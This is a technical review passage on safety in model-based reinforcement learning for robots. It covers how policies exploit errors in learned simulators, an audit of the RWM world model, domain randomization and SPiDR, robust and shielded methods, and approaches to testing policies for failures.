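
1/(1−γ) < √(2b/ε_P).

With ε_P = 0.01 and b = 1, the effective horizon has to stay below about 14 steps, or 15 by the paper's exact formula. At 100 steps, the exact formula rules out only reversals of more than 33.1 points.

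Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a controller that plans a short way ahead in a learned model and replans at every step. When the task was to swing a two-link pendulum upright, the controller's predicted and actual returns differed little. The paper suggests that this is probably because of the short horizon, and that replanning may also help compensate for model errors.

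### No reserve at the constraint

Replanning would not save the car, because by the time the policy detects that the car is slowing too little, the car is already braking as hard as it can. A policy that had planned to brake gently from 40 m could still brake harder. Training removed that reserve because keeping it reduced reward. As Liu and colleagues proved for cost budgets, the best permitted policy lies exactly at the limit whenever exceeding the limit would increase reward.

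The car's policy starts to brake 1 m earlier than the model requires, so the car still stops in time if its real deceleration is as low as 7.7 m/s², 4% below the model's value. An error in the other direction does little harm. If the real car brakes at 9 m/s², it stops after 22.2 m, and the policy loses less than 3 m of reward. So even if the model is as likely to overestimate the deceleration as to underestimate it, the errors do not cancel, because a large enough overestimate causes a crash, while an underestimate only makes the car stop slightly early.

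A policy that uses its whole budget in simulation likewise exceeds it in reality if the simulator underestimates the cost at all, and As and colleagues bound the excess by the mismatch between the simulator and reality along the policy's own path.

Sometimes the model's internal state no longer contains a hazard. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, describe a hypothetical robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the model has lost the obstacle's position, it predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution may leave too little time to stop. They also note that two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that matters for safety. A model that learns only what it needs to predict reward may therefore discard that fact.

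### Why an accurate model can give a poor policy

Choosing the model with the lowest average prediction error can still produce a policy that crashes. The usual test measures the error one step ahead, averaged over recorded states the model was not trained on. For the car, suppose 99% of the recorded steps are cruising and 1% are full braking. One model is exact while cruising but predicts braking at 8 m/s² instead of 7, an error of 0.02 m/s per braking step, so its average error is 0.0002 m/s. A second model is off by 0.002 m/s at every step, which makes its average error ten times as large, but it predicts braking at 7.1 m/s². The policy trained on the first model crashes, while one trained on the second with the same 1 m reserve starts braking 29.2 m from the wall and stops 0.6 m before it.

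Lambert and colleagues named this problem *objective mismatch*. The model is trained to make the recorded next states as likely as possible, but the controller uses it to maximise reward, and improving the first does not necessarily improve the second. They compared accuracy and reward for 1,000 models of cartpole and 2,400 of a running robot called half-cheetah. Models that were more accurate on recordings of expert behaviour tended to yield more reward, but accuracy on data spread over the whole range of states had no clear relationship with reward.

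They also showed that changing a small part of a model can make its controller much worse. Starting from a cartpole model whose controller earned a reward of 176, they altered only the last layer of the network, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, and the model's accuracy on the validation data improved slightly. This shows that an accurate model can have a poor controller, but because they searched for such a model deliberately, it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces one.

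Lambert and colleagues then gave more weight to training data near the best route through the task. This improved the controller's performance when the data set was small. They acknowledge the drawback that one has to know the best route in advance.

Later work tries to identify which model errors matter. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that a model accurate everywhere would be sufficient for planning, but is neither necessary nor achievable with a network of limited size. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tests this by holding a model's total error fixed and moving it between different parts of the state. Planning success was only weakly related to the total error, but strongly related to the error in the quantities the decision depended on. For the car, those quantities are its distance and speed under full braking. For a walking robot, it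 is much harder to say in advance which of 45 numbers matter, and when.

The mismatch can also reverse the ranking of models. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model on a navigation task. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst for reaching distant goals. The three also received different amounts of history, so accuracy itself may not be the cause. Singh likewise found that better predictions did not reliably produce walking policies for ANYmal D.

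## Experiments with policies trained inside learned simulators

Policies trained entirely inside a learned simulator can work on real robots. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, trained walking policies for the ANYmal D and the Unitree G1 humanoid inside a neural network and ran them on the physical robots without further training. The robots followed velocity commands and kept their balance after unexpected impacts. On hardware, the policy scored 0.90 for following commands, the same as a policy trained in a high-fidelity physics simulator.

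The method saved no time overall. Learning to walk took 5 minutes inside the network, compared with 10 in the physics simulator. But training the network first took 50 minutes and used 6 million steps from a physics simulator. Li and colleagues think such methods are mainly useful where no accurate or fast simulator exists.

To limit compounding error, Li and colleagues train their network, RWM, to predict eight steps in a row, feeding each prediction back in and minimising the average error over all eight. An episode ends when the robot's body touches the ground, and RWM also learns to predict these falls. During policy training, a predicted fall ends the rollout, so the policy loses the reward it would have earned afterwards.

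Even so, the policy exploited the model early in training. Its predicted reward rose above its true reward, which Li and colleagues attribute to small optimistic errors in the model. The gap narrowed as a simulated robot kept running the current policy and RWM learned from the new data. This correction depends on failures, and the robot failed more than 20 times on average during this phase. Such failures could wreck a real robot, so Li and colleagues did this part of the training in a physics simulator.

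### Learning from recordings alone

A follow-up system, RWM-U, learns only from existing recordings, so no new data can correct its errors. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, instead discourage the policy from going where the model is unreliable. Five output heads, small networks on top of one shared network, each predict the next state. They tend to agree in situations that resemble the recordings and to disagree elsewhere. If u is the spread of their predictions, the policy trains on the reward

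r − λu.

This has the same form as the cost penalty in safe reinforcement learning, but λ weights disagreement instead of harm.

The penalty weight λ has to be about right. At λ = 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model, but under real dynamics the robot had collisions or could not walk at all. At 2 or above, it stood still or barely moved. At 1 it walked well. The right λ could not have been identified from the reward in the model, since that reward was also high for policies that failed.

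Li and colleagues also varied how much of the training data came from the real ANYmal D, keeping the total at a million steps:

| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that had collected the data scored 0.79, and one trained in a carefully tuned physics simulator scored 0.88. About an hour of real walking data improved the policy, but more data made it worse and caused more failures. Li and colleagues think this is because the real recordings lack risky behaviour such as falls. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the number of falls separately.

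### An independent audit

In November 2026 Singh tested which versions of this system yield walking policies. Li and colleagues had released their code, one trained five-headed model, a walking policy and a recording of 10,000 time steps, or 200 seconds, of simulated walking. The recording has ten episodes of one trotting gait, with about twenty different velocity commands and no falls. Singh rebuilt the network and confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code.

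To test policies, Singh built a separate physics simulator of ANYmal D in MuJoCo and tuned it to the recording. Singh checked it by running the released policy, which fell in only 1 of 80 episodes. Singh then trained policies inside each learned simulator and ran them in the MuJoCo model. At first Singh judged them by the training reward, but this favoured standing still. Policies from the two most damaged simulators never moved, so they never fell, and they ranked third and fourth of nine. Singh therefore added a walking score, which measures how closely the robot follows its commands and counts every step after a fall as zero. The released policy scores 0.942, compared with 0.069 for standing still.

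The audit covers only one robot with one gait on flat ground. One person carried it out, testing the policies in a hand-built simulator and not on a physical robot. The work ran on a 2017 laptop, which limited most policies to 500 training updates, so even those that Singh counts as walking often fell.

Singh did confirm the main claim behind RWM's training method. Singh held out each of the ten episodes once and compared models trained on their own eight-step predictions with models that always received the true previous state during training. The models trained on true states were slightly better one step ahead, but after 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds, they had 5.9 times as much error and were worse on every episode. Choosing between the two methods by one-step accuracy would therefore have favored the one that was worse over long predictions. Singh also found that models trained to predict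 only one or two steps amplified small errors in their own state, while those trained on eight or more damped them.

### Simulators that almost never predict a fall

Policies trained in simulators that accurately predicted the recording still failed to walk. Singh trained policies in three rebuilt simulators, each with a single head and therefore no disagreement penalty. All three policies fell in all 80 test episodes, although their predicted returns were 3.79 to 5.13. A policy trained in the released model fell in only 10% of episodes, with a predicted return of 2.07.

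The failing policies looked safe in the rebuilt simulators. At most one in 512 of their episodes there (0.2%) ended in a fall, so a tester searching for falls would have found almost none. The recording contains no falls, so the part of the network that predicts them had no examples to learn from. Even when Singh supplied the true history of a robot about to fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases.

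The policies' states and joint commands were also far from the recorded data, as expected if the policies were exploiting the model. They were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recording as those of the released policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released model. Only 13% of the velocity commands in policy training were close to any in the recording.

The disagreement penalty alone did not solve the problem. In a rebuilt simulator with five heads, one policy stood still and another fell in every test episode.

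More data did not solve the problem either, but the test was flawed. Singh recorded 6 million steps in the MuJoCo model, including random motion and runs of failed policies, and trained new five-headed simulators on them. As a policy trained in one of these simulators, its imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1. The heads' predictions differed so much that the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end the episode at once. Singh later found that the simulators' training had mistakenly weighted the parts of the state differently from the original and had covered only about a tenth of the data. The result therefore does not show that a large, varied data set would fail with proper training, and RWM's success on hardware suggests that it can work.

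### What the heads' disagreement measures

The penalty works only if disagreement reflects how wrong the model is. Singh tested this on the released model with 20 separate rollouts. At 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and true error was 0.90, where 1 means both give the same order. Some of this correlation arises because disagreement and error both grow during a rollout, but a correlation of 0.42 remained with the rollout and the time step held fixed.

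However, the disagreement greatly underestimated the size of the errors. If errors follow a normal distribution and the predicted standard deviation is correct, 68% of them lie within one standard deviation. At 100 steps, only 4.6% did. To cover 68%, the disagreement would need to have been 6.6 times as large one step ahead and 31 times as large at 100 steps. Even these figures may understate the problem, because the model may have trained on the recording Singh used for the test.

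No single λ can correct a factor that grows from 6.6 to 31, though a larger λ could make up for a constant one. The penalty is weakest relative to the error late in the rollout, where the errors are largest.

The design explains part of the shortfall. The heads share 89% of their parameters, which limits how much their predictions can differ. The released code also feeds the average of the five predictions back to every head, so their differences cannot build up. When Singh fed each head its own predictions instead, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. A separate multiplier for each prediction length brought coverage to within ten percentage points of 68%, but large errors remained too common, with 84% of errors at 100 steps within two standard deviations instead of 95%.

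Each head also estimates the randomness in the robot's own motion. Li and colleagues found this estimate low and concluded that the motion has little randomness. Singh showed that the training loss would make the estimate small in any case. The loss takes a random sample from the predicted distribution, which has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and squares its distance from the true value y. On average this gives

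(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is smallest at σ = 0 whatever the data. This does not affect the policy, because the penalty uses only the disagreement between heads.

### More accurate copies, worse policies

So far, only policies trained in the released model or in two lightly compressed copies of it had walked. Singh therefore changed the released model in small steps to see when policies trained in it would no longer walk. Each change involved fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on data from the MuJoCo model. Singh trained two or three policies in each of 18 fine-tuned copies. A copy failed if at least two of its policies had a walking score below 0.15. Two policies trained in the unaltered model had scored 0.61 and 0.57.

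All 18 copies predicted the MuJoCo robot's walking more accurately than the released model did, both one and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them failed to produce a walking policy. At the original learning rate, three of the four copies with 5 steps of fine-tuning still produced walking policies, but all eight copies with 20 or 80 steps failed. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all failed, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error.

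Only two copies had lower error than the released model at 100 steps, so the longer test did detect some damage. But its ranking of the simulators did not clearly match the ranking by their policies either (correlation 0.16, 95% interval −0.34 to 0.65).

Singh preregistered the main ranking tests, fixing the rules for a verdict before collecting the data. The tests were meant to show whether either of two measures ranks simulators better than short-range prediction error does. One is how fast a simulator amplifies small errors, and the other is whether changes in its predicted joint angles match its predicted joint speeds. Both tests were inconclusive.

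The audit does not establish why fine-tuning harmed the policies. One untested explanation is that fine-tuning made the heads disagree more in most copies, so the same λ penalized walking too heavily for the policies to learn it.

### Running a trusted policy inside the simulator

The most promising check was to take a policy already known to work and run it in each learned simulator before training a new one there. Singh used the released policy, which walks in the MuJoCo model. In this check the policy chooses each action from the simulator's latest prediction, as a policy does during training, whereas tests of prediction error replay recorded actions. If the policy falls over or stops following its commands, the simulator is probably at fault.

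Singh ranked the released model and its 18 copies in this way and compared each ranking with how well the policies trained in them walked. Ranking the simulators by how well the trusted policy followed its commands gave a correlation of 0.79, and ranking them by the heads' disagreement during that policy's run gave 0.84. Ranking by eight-step prediction error gave about −0.4, so the more accurate simulators tended to produce worse policies.

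The check also exposed a fault that did not show up in prediction error. One simulator, trained for longer on the 6 million MuJoCo steps, had lower prediction error than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But the trusted policy fell in 39% of its episodes inside that simulator and in none inside the released model.

These rankings are secondary results, and the scores for following commands differed by only a few percentage points. All 19 simulators also come from the same released model. More fine-tuning moved a copy further from that model, which alone may have worsened both the trusted policy's run and the new policies. If so, the check might be of little use for a simulator built from scratch. It also needs a policy that already works, which a team with a new robot may not have. And because a trusted policy stays in the states it normally visits, a new policy may still encounter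 simulator errors in other states.

### Why short planning shows less exploitation

*Dream-MPC* measured the small gap between predicted and actual returns on a single task, swinging up the two-link pendulum, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each. Its controller plans 15 steps ahead. It makes five slightly different versions of the actions a trained policy proposes, improves each with one gradient step on the predicted return, and carries out only the first action of the best version before replanning. Policies in RWM, by contrast, train on rollouts of 100 steps.

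The pendulum's model also keeps learning from data that the current controller collects. If the controller exploits an error in the model, the true outcome soon enters the training data. The same kind of data reduced RWM's inflated rewards, but Singh's rebuilt simulators never received any. The pendulum task is also more forgiving. No failure cuts its fixed-length episodes short, so the model cannot make a policy look safe by failing to predict a fall.

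Short plans seem to matter on other tasks too. Planning further ahead sometimes lowered the controller's score, which *Dream-MPC* suggests may be due to errors in the model. But neither *Dream-MPC* nor Singh's audit separates the effects of short plans, fresh data and a forgiving task. Thirty test episodes are also too few to reveal rare failures.

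## Training that allows for model error, and the failures that remain

The most common defence against a wrong model is *domain randomization*, which trains a policy on many versions of a simulator. Before each rollout, the program randomly draws uncertain parameters, such as friction, mass or motor strength, from a chosen range, so the policy cannot rely on one exact value. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) states the method's premise that a broad enough range will include the real-world values.

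*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes an early success from 2017, in which an object detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Walking robots were harder, and for one four-legged robot, randomizing the physics worked only after engineers had improved the model of its motors. They then randomized only the remaining uncertainty.

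### An average over simulators

Domain randomization usually averages both reward and cost over the simulators. If ξ stands for the parameters drawn at random, training has to solve:

maximise E_ξ[J_ξ(π)] subject to E_ξ[C_ξ(π)] ≤ d.

Suppose the engineer samples the car's deceleration uniformly between 7 and 9 m/s² and allows a crash in 1% of simulated episodes. The best policy brakes as late as this limit allows, 28.5 m from the wall, and crashes only if the deceleration is below 7.02 m/s². The real car decelerates at 7 m/s², so it hits the wall in every rollout, although only at about 1 m/s.

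A policy can break its limit even when every simulator is close to reality. As and colleagues prove this with a system that makes a single choice between two actions. Either action leads at random to a risky state or a harmless one, and the system then stays there forever. Every step in the risky state earns one point of reward and one of cost, while the harmless state gives neither. With an error of one percentage point, the probabilities of reaching the risky state are:

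| | In every simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 51% | 52% |
| Action B | 50% | 51% |

With γ = 0.99, reaching the risky state incurs a total cost of 99 points, and the budget is 51% of that, or 50.49. In the simulators, action A has a cost of exactly 50.49 and earns more reward than B, so the trained policy chooses A. In reality, A has a cost of 51.48, which exceeds the budget, so the only safe policy is always to choose B.

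The policy in this example fails because the simulators share an error and the policy leaves no safety margin. The simulators are all identical, so the failure does not come from averaging over good and bad ones. The excess cost is less than one point and shrinks in proportion to the error. The example proves that a close simulator cannot guarantee compliance, but it does not show that small errors cause large violations.

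Widening the range does not always help. When As and colleagues widened the throttle setting of a simulated race car from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policy still broke its limit in the test environment. The training simulator left out the forces between tyres and ground, which no throttle setting can reproduce. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) warns that a very broad range can also include situations that no policy can solve, which makes training less stable and the policy worse.

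### A price on disagreement

As and colleagues designed SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", to keep the real cost within the budget. It starts from a bound on that cost:

C_real(π) ≤ E_ξ[C_ξ(π)] + (γL/(1−γ)) E_ξ E_(s,a)[W_ξ(s,a)].

W_ξ(s,a) is the Wasserstein distance between the next state in simulator ξ and the next state in reality. L is the maximum rate at which expected future cost can change with the state. The inner average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. Like the simulation lemma's bound, this bound grows with the effective horizon, but it includes only the model errors at those visited states and actions.

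The second term is the most by which the simulators can underestimate the cost. If training adds it to the simulated cost, a policy that stays within the budget in simulation also does so in reality. But nobody can compute W without data from the real system. SPiDR therefore substitutes the disagreement among simulators, v(s,a). To calculate it, n simulators with different parameters each predict the next state from the same state and action, and v is the variance of their predictions, summed over the components of the state. Training then uses the penalised cost

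c(s,a) + λ v(s,a).

The algorithm changes ordinary domain randomization only in how it records the cost:

1. The policy chooses an action, and the main simulator computes the next state, the reward and the cost.
2. The n additional simulators compute their own next states from the same starting point, which gives v.
3. The program records the penalised cost and continues from the main simulator's state.
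4. After enough rollouts, any algorithm for constrained problems can update the policy.

On three simulated robots, eight additional simulators were enough to keep the cost within its limit, and using up to 32 made training only slightly slower.

As and colleagues also tested the method on two real machines, a remote-controlled race car and the four-legged Unitree Go1. The car's cost depended on how hard it hit obstacles and whether it left the arena. The Go1 incurred a cost of 1 at each step when a joint came too close to the end of its range, because its legs can then collide and make it fall. Policies trained with plain domain randomization stayed within the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on both machines. SPiDR's policies stayed within it on both, in five trials on the car and ten on the Go1.

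The extra caution reduced reward only slightly. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomization because its slower policies did not overshoot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward between simulation and hardware. However, the trials measured average cost, and there were too few of them to rule out rare failures.

Choosing the penalty weight λ also required real trials. As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, then gradually reducing λ on the real machine until the measured cost approaches the budget. They correctly argue that the first deployment is already safe if the initial λ is large enough, but judging what is large enough requires some idea of how wrong the simulator is.

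A simpler alternative is to train with a smaller budget. As and colleagues tried this on the race car with budgets of 7.5 and 0. The real cost fell but remained too high, and the training algorithm did not find a policy that met the constraint with a budget of zero. A smaller budget also adds the same caution everywhere, whereas v is large mainly where small differences matter. For a pole balancing on a cart, disagreement peaked near the upright position, where a slight push determines which way the pole falls.

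### When the simulators share a mistake

SPiDR's disagreement v measures how much the simulators differ from one another, but they can differ much more from reality. Suppose each simulator draws the car's deceleration from the range 7.9 to 8.1 m/s². After one step, their predicted speeds differ by at most 0.004 m/s, but each is wrong by at least 0.018 m/s.

The example with two actions shows another weakness of v. Because v compares random samples of the next state, it also measures chance variation, so it is not zero even though the simulators are identical. Its expected value is 0.2499 for the unsafe action and 0.25 for the safe one, so it does not identify the unsafe action. A penalty on v can still make training more cautious here, but only in the way a smaller budget would.

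The theory behind SPiDR deals with shared mistakes by assumption. As and colleagues assume that the real system differs from the average of the simulators by at most ε, and that the simulators' predictions always have some minimum spread. They then prove that with high probability

W ≤ C₁v + C₂ε + (terms that shrink as n grows),

where C₁ and C₂ do not depend on v. Adding simulators does not remove the ε term, which stands for the error they have in common.

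The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On six simulated tasks, the test environment differed from training in ways the randomization had not covered, such as a pole of a different length or tyre forces that the training simulator lacked. SPiDR met the limit on all six, whereas domain randomization and training on a single simulator met it on none. Disagreement among simulators about one parameter can apparently indicate an error elsewhere. This is probably because aggressive driving magnifies both uncertainty about the throttle and the effect of missing tyre forces. But if an obstacle is missing from every simulator, driving towards it creates no disagreement.

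### Planning for the worst model

Another approach replaces the average over models with the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives the formal definition of a *robust constrained Markov decision process*. Written with costs, the problem is:

maximise min_P J_P(π) subject to C_P(π) ≤ d for every P in 𝒫,

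where 𝒫 is a set of models that the engineer considers possible. If the real system is in the set, the policy meets its cost limit in reality. For a car with a deceleration between 7 and 9 m/s², a policy that must never crash starts to brake at least 28.6 m from the wall. But if rain reduces the deceleration to 6 m/s², the real car lies outside the set, and a policy that brakes at 28.6 m hits the wall at 7.6 m/s.

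Such problems are hard to solve, because training has to find the worst model for each new policy. The model that is worst for reward may also differ from the one that is worst for cost. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search with a method called RAMU. They start from a probability distribution over models and define the expected future cost of an action as

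Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ ρ(E[Q(s′,a′)]).

The expectation E averages over the randomness within one model, and ρ is a risk measure applied across the models. If ρ is CVaR, for example, each step might count only the most costly tenth of the models. Queeney and Benosman prove that limiting this cost is equivalent to limiting the expected cost under the worst reweighting of the models that ρ allows. Training needs only one environment, so engineers can use RAMU without an adjustable simulator.

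RAMU's theory treats model errors in different states as independent. A car with weak brakes at 20 m/s probably has weak brakes at 10 m/s too, but the method cannot use that connection. Instead, it assumes a new unfavorable error at every step.

The evidence for RAMU is mixed. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compares it with a method that guards against the single worst model. RAMU earned slightly more reward but was unsafe in 20% of the test environments, while the worst-case method was still unsafe in 13%.

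On the Go1, RAMU's policies followed their commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial. As and colleagues attribute the falls mainly to RAMU's use of a single simulator. They ran RAMU with its default settings and without domain randomization, which they think could have helped. The comparison therefore favours SPiDR over that implementation of RAMU, but is weak evidence about robust planning in general.

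### Staying where a learned model is reliable

Training with a learned simulator can also avoid the regions where the model is unreliable. The usual precaution is to keep rollouts short, but a policy trained that way may ignore later consequences. Infoprop, a method from Frauenknecht and colleagues, lets a rollout continue as long as its predictions seem trustworthy.

Infoprop uses several networks that each predict a probability distribution for the next state. It combines their predictions into one and estimates how much uncertainty about the real next state remains because the networks disagree. Infoprop ends a rollout if this uncertainty exceeds a threshold at any step, which suggests that the policy has left the region covered by data. It also ends the rollout if the sum of this uncertainty over all steps exceeds a second threshold, which catches small errors that build up slowly.

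In one application, the Mini Wheelbot, a small self-balancing unicycle robot, learned to race from data collected during its own driving. After 11 minutes of real driving, its policy substantially outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a model. Each round of driving also supplied new data that could correct the model.

Infoprop assumes that the networks are right on average wherever they agree. This assumption can fail for the same reason as with SPiDR. Networks trained only on the recordings of gentle braking, for example, might all predict the same wrong deceleration at full brake pressure. Infoprop's thresholds also depend on the scale of the disagreement, which was up to 31 times too small in the model Singh audited.

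*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that uses Infoprop to train a safety filter alongside the policy. Dyna-SAuR first learns a model from initial data, then trains the filter inside that model, counting any exit from the reliable region as a failure, just like a fall. At each step, the filter divides the possible actions into permitted and forbidden ones and replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. The policy collects new data with the filter switched on. As the reliable region grows, the next filter can permit more actions.

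Eisele and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, moving a cart with a balanced pole to a goal and making a two-legged robot walk. They counted failures during training, after every method had received the same amount of initial data. The other methods failed at least 100 times as often as Dyna-SAuR, which failed at most once per training run on the cart task. Dyna-SAuR earned as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian on the walking task, and more than the other safe methods on the cart task. Infoprop without a filter earned more on both, so the filter reduced performance.

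On the walking task, Dyna-SAuR's reward also stopped improving, and the reliable region grew less than on the cart task. Eisele and colleagues say that expanding the region efficiently in systems with many dimensions is an unsolved problem, and that safety carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate inside the region. Frauenknecht and colleagues add that the method gives no rigorous guarantee, because the filter is itself a trained approximation.

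### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield can offer a stronger guarantee if engineers calculate which actions are safe instead of training a model to predict this. In the car example, the shield would let the policy hold the car's speed for another step only if at least 28.6 m would remain afterwards, and would otherwise apply the brakes. This works however badly the policy was trained, provided the brakes always slow the car by at least 7 m/s².

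*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares shields that replace an unsafe action with a safe fallback, change it to the closest safe action, or offer the policy only safe actions. All the designs prevented violations on a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor, and using the safe fallback performed best on average. Subtracting some reward whenever the shield intervened improved training further.

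These guarantees require a model whose predictions include everything the real system might do. The model can be much simpler than the full simulator, but it must cover the worst disturbance and the largest modelling error. Krasowski and colleagues say that these methods do not apply where no such model exists.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build such a model from data. They count how often each action leads from one state to another and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each transition. The shield then assumes the most dangerous probabilities within those intervals.

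Suppose a robot fell once in 100 trials of an action, and the limit for the whole episode is a 2% chance of falling. The estimated probability is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. A shield that trusts the estimate would allow the action, whereas a robust one would forbid it. After 100 falls in 10,000 trials, the top of the interval is only 1.2%, so the robust shield allows the action too. It then deducts the risk from the limit, which leaves a chance of about 0.8% for the rest of the episode. (The actual method uses wider intervals, so that all of them hold at once with 95% confidence.)

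Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested both kinds of shield on media streaming, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. With small or moderate samples, shields that treated the estimates as exact often missed the required safety level, though many earned high rewards. The robust shields met the safety level but earned less until they had more data. In one version of Pacman, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement.

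The guarantee depends on where the samples come from, and in these tests they came from the same system the policy later ran in. If an engineer instead samples a simulator that underestimates the chance of a fall, more data only narrows the interval around the wrong probability. The method also needs a finite list of states relevant to safety, which is hard to draw up for a walking robot.

### What caution costs

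The performance lost to caution has a simple upper limit. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, consider any estimate f(π) that never exceeds a policy's true value V(π). Let π_f be the policy with the highest estimate and π* the truly best one. Then

V(π*) − V(π_f) ≤ V(π*) − f(π_f) ≤ V(π*) − f(π*).

The first step holds because f never overestimates, and the second because π_f has the highest estimate. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the estimate undervalues the best policy. This loss is small if the estimate is only slightly pessimistic, but the engineer needs a reliable limit on the model error to know that the estimate is pessimistic at all.

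For the car, allowing for a deceleration of 7 m/s² means braking 28.6 m from the wall. If the true value is 8 m/s², the car stops 3.6 m before the wall instead of 1 m, a small extra margin that can prevent a crash. Allowing for ice, at 4 m/s², means braking from 50 m and stopping 25 m short on a dry road. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) argues that SPiDR's penalty can likewise become too conservative when the range of simulators is wide, and can hinder learning. Measurements of the real system can narrow this range, so they are valuable even when there are too few to train on.

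SPiDR's guarantee also depends on the assumed range of simulators. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out that this guarantee does not certify a particular policy in a particular real environment. Their proposed test, Dejavu, uses recordings of an older, safe policy running on the real system. It reweights the recorded costs by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. It then calculates an upper confidence limit on the new policy's expected cost and approves the policy only if that limit is within the budget.

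A poor simulator can then delay approval, but it does not weaken the guarantee. However, the guarantee holds only if the old policy has some probability of taking every action the new one might take, and the weights stay below a known maximum. If the old policy never braked fully, its recordings contain no information about full braking. The test also certifies only expected cost, so it can approve a policy that crashes once in 1,000 episodes.

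## Searching over starting conditions and environment settings

In the simplest searches for a policy's failures, the tester chooses a *test case*, runs the policy on it and records the result. A test case consists of a starting state, such as the car's distance and speed, and any constant environment settings, such as a robot's mass. The tester changes nothing after the rollout begins, whereas some other searches add new disturbances at every step.

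### Failures the policy could have avoided

Some crashes don't show a flaw in the policy, because no policy could have avoided them. Suppose the tester varies the car's starting speed and its distance from the wall. The policy always brakes 26 m from the wall, but at 22 m/s the car needs 22² / 16 = 30.25 m to stop. At that speed, a car that starts 100 m away crashes because the policy brakes too late, while a car that starts 28 m away would crash under any policy. A search that doesn't distinguish these cases may return mostly unavoidable crashes, because they have the worst margins.

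One way to check whether a failure was avoidable is to run a second, strong policy on the same case. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count a failure only if an independently trained policy succeeds where the tested one fails. That success shows the task was possible, but the check can discard genuine failures because the second policy may also fail at possible tasks. On a driving task, their second policy failed 2.5% of random tests.

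This check can also give a wrong result by chance. In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) note that they know of no way to control all the randomness in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator where other cars choose their turns at random. The second policy may succeed there because it met easier traffic.

In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) run each test case on a set of policies. They accept a case as solvable if at least one policy passes, and define its difficulty as the share that fail. If four of five policies fail, the difficulty is 0.8, but if all five fail, it is zero because no policy has shown that the case can be solved. They then group the cases by the behaviour each one provokes and keep the hardest in each group. The resulting tests can be reused on new policies, which spreads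 the computation needed to run so many policies over later uses.

A planning algorithm can instead calculate whether a safe policy existed. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) defines a state as safe if some policy can avoid all harm from there, whatever the outcomes of its actions. A safe state from which the tested policy can still cause harm is a *bug*. A *fault* is a decision that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. For the car that starts at 100 m, every state on the way to the wall is a bug until the distance falls below 30.25 m. The fault is the decision to hold the speed at the last moment when braking would still have worked.

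The TarjanSafe algorithm tries the available actions in a state and accepts one only if every possible outcome is also safe. A loop of harmless states counts as safe, since the system can stay in it forever. To find faults, the program works backwards through a failed rollout and stores each result for reuse. The benchmarks included stacking blocks, balancing a pole and driving a truck that must not pass the end of a line. TarjanSafe classified most states in a fraction of a second and found at least one fault in 86% of the failed rollouts.

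This method can also prove that a crash was unavoidable, which running a second policy cannot do. But it needs a model that lists every possible outcome of every action, and few robots have one. Its definition of a bug is based only on the worst case. If the best policy would crash in 1% of rollouts from some state and the tested policy crashes in half of them, the state does not count as a bug, because no policy is completely safe there.

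### Random testing

The simplest search is to draw test cases at random from a chosen range. If a fraction p of the cases fail, finding the first failure takes 1/p tests on average. That is about 100 tests for a policy that fails in 1% of cases, and about a million for one that fails in one case in a million. The tests are independent, so they can run in parallel on many computers, and the method doesn't rely on assumptions about where failures lie, which could be wrong. The share of tests that fail also estimates the failure rate in use, provided the tester draws each kind of case as often as it occurs there.

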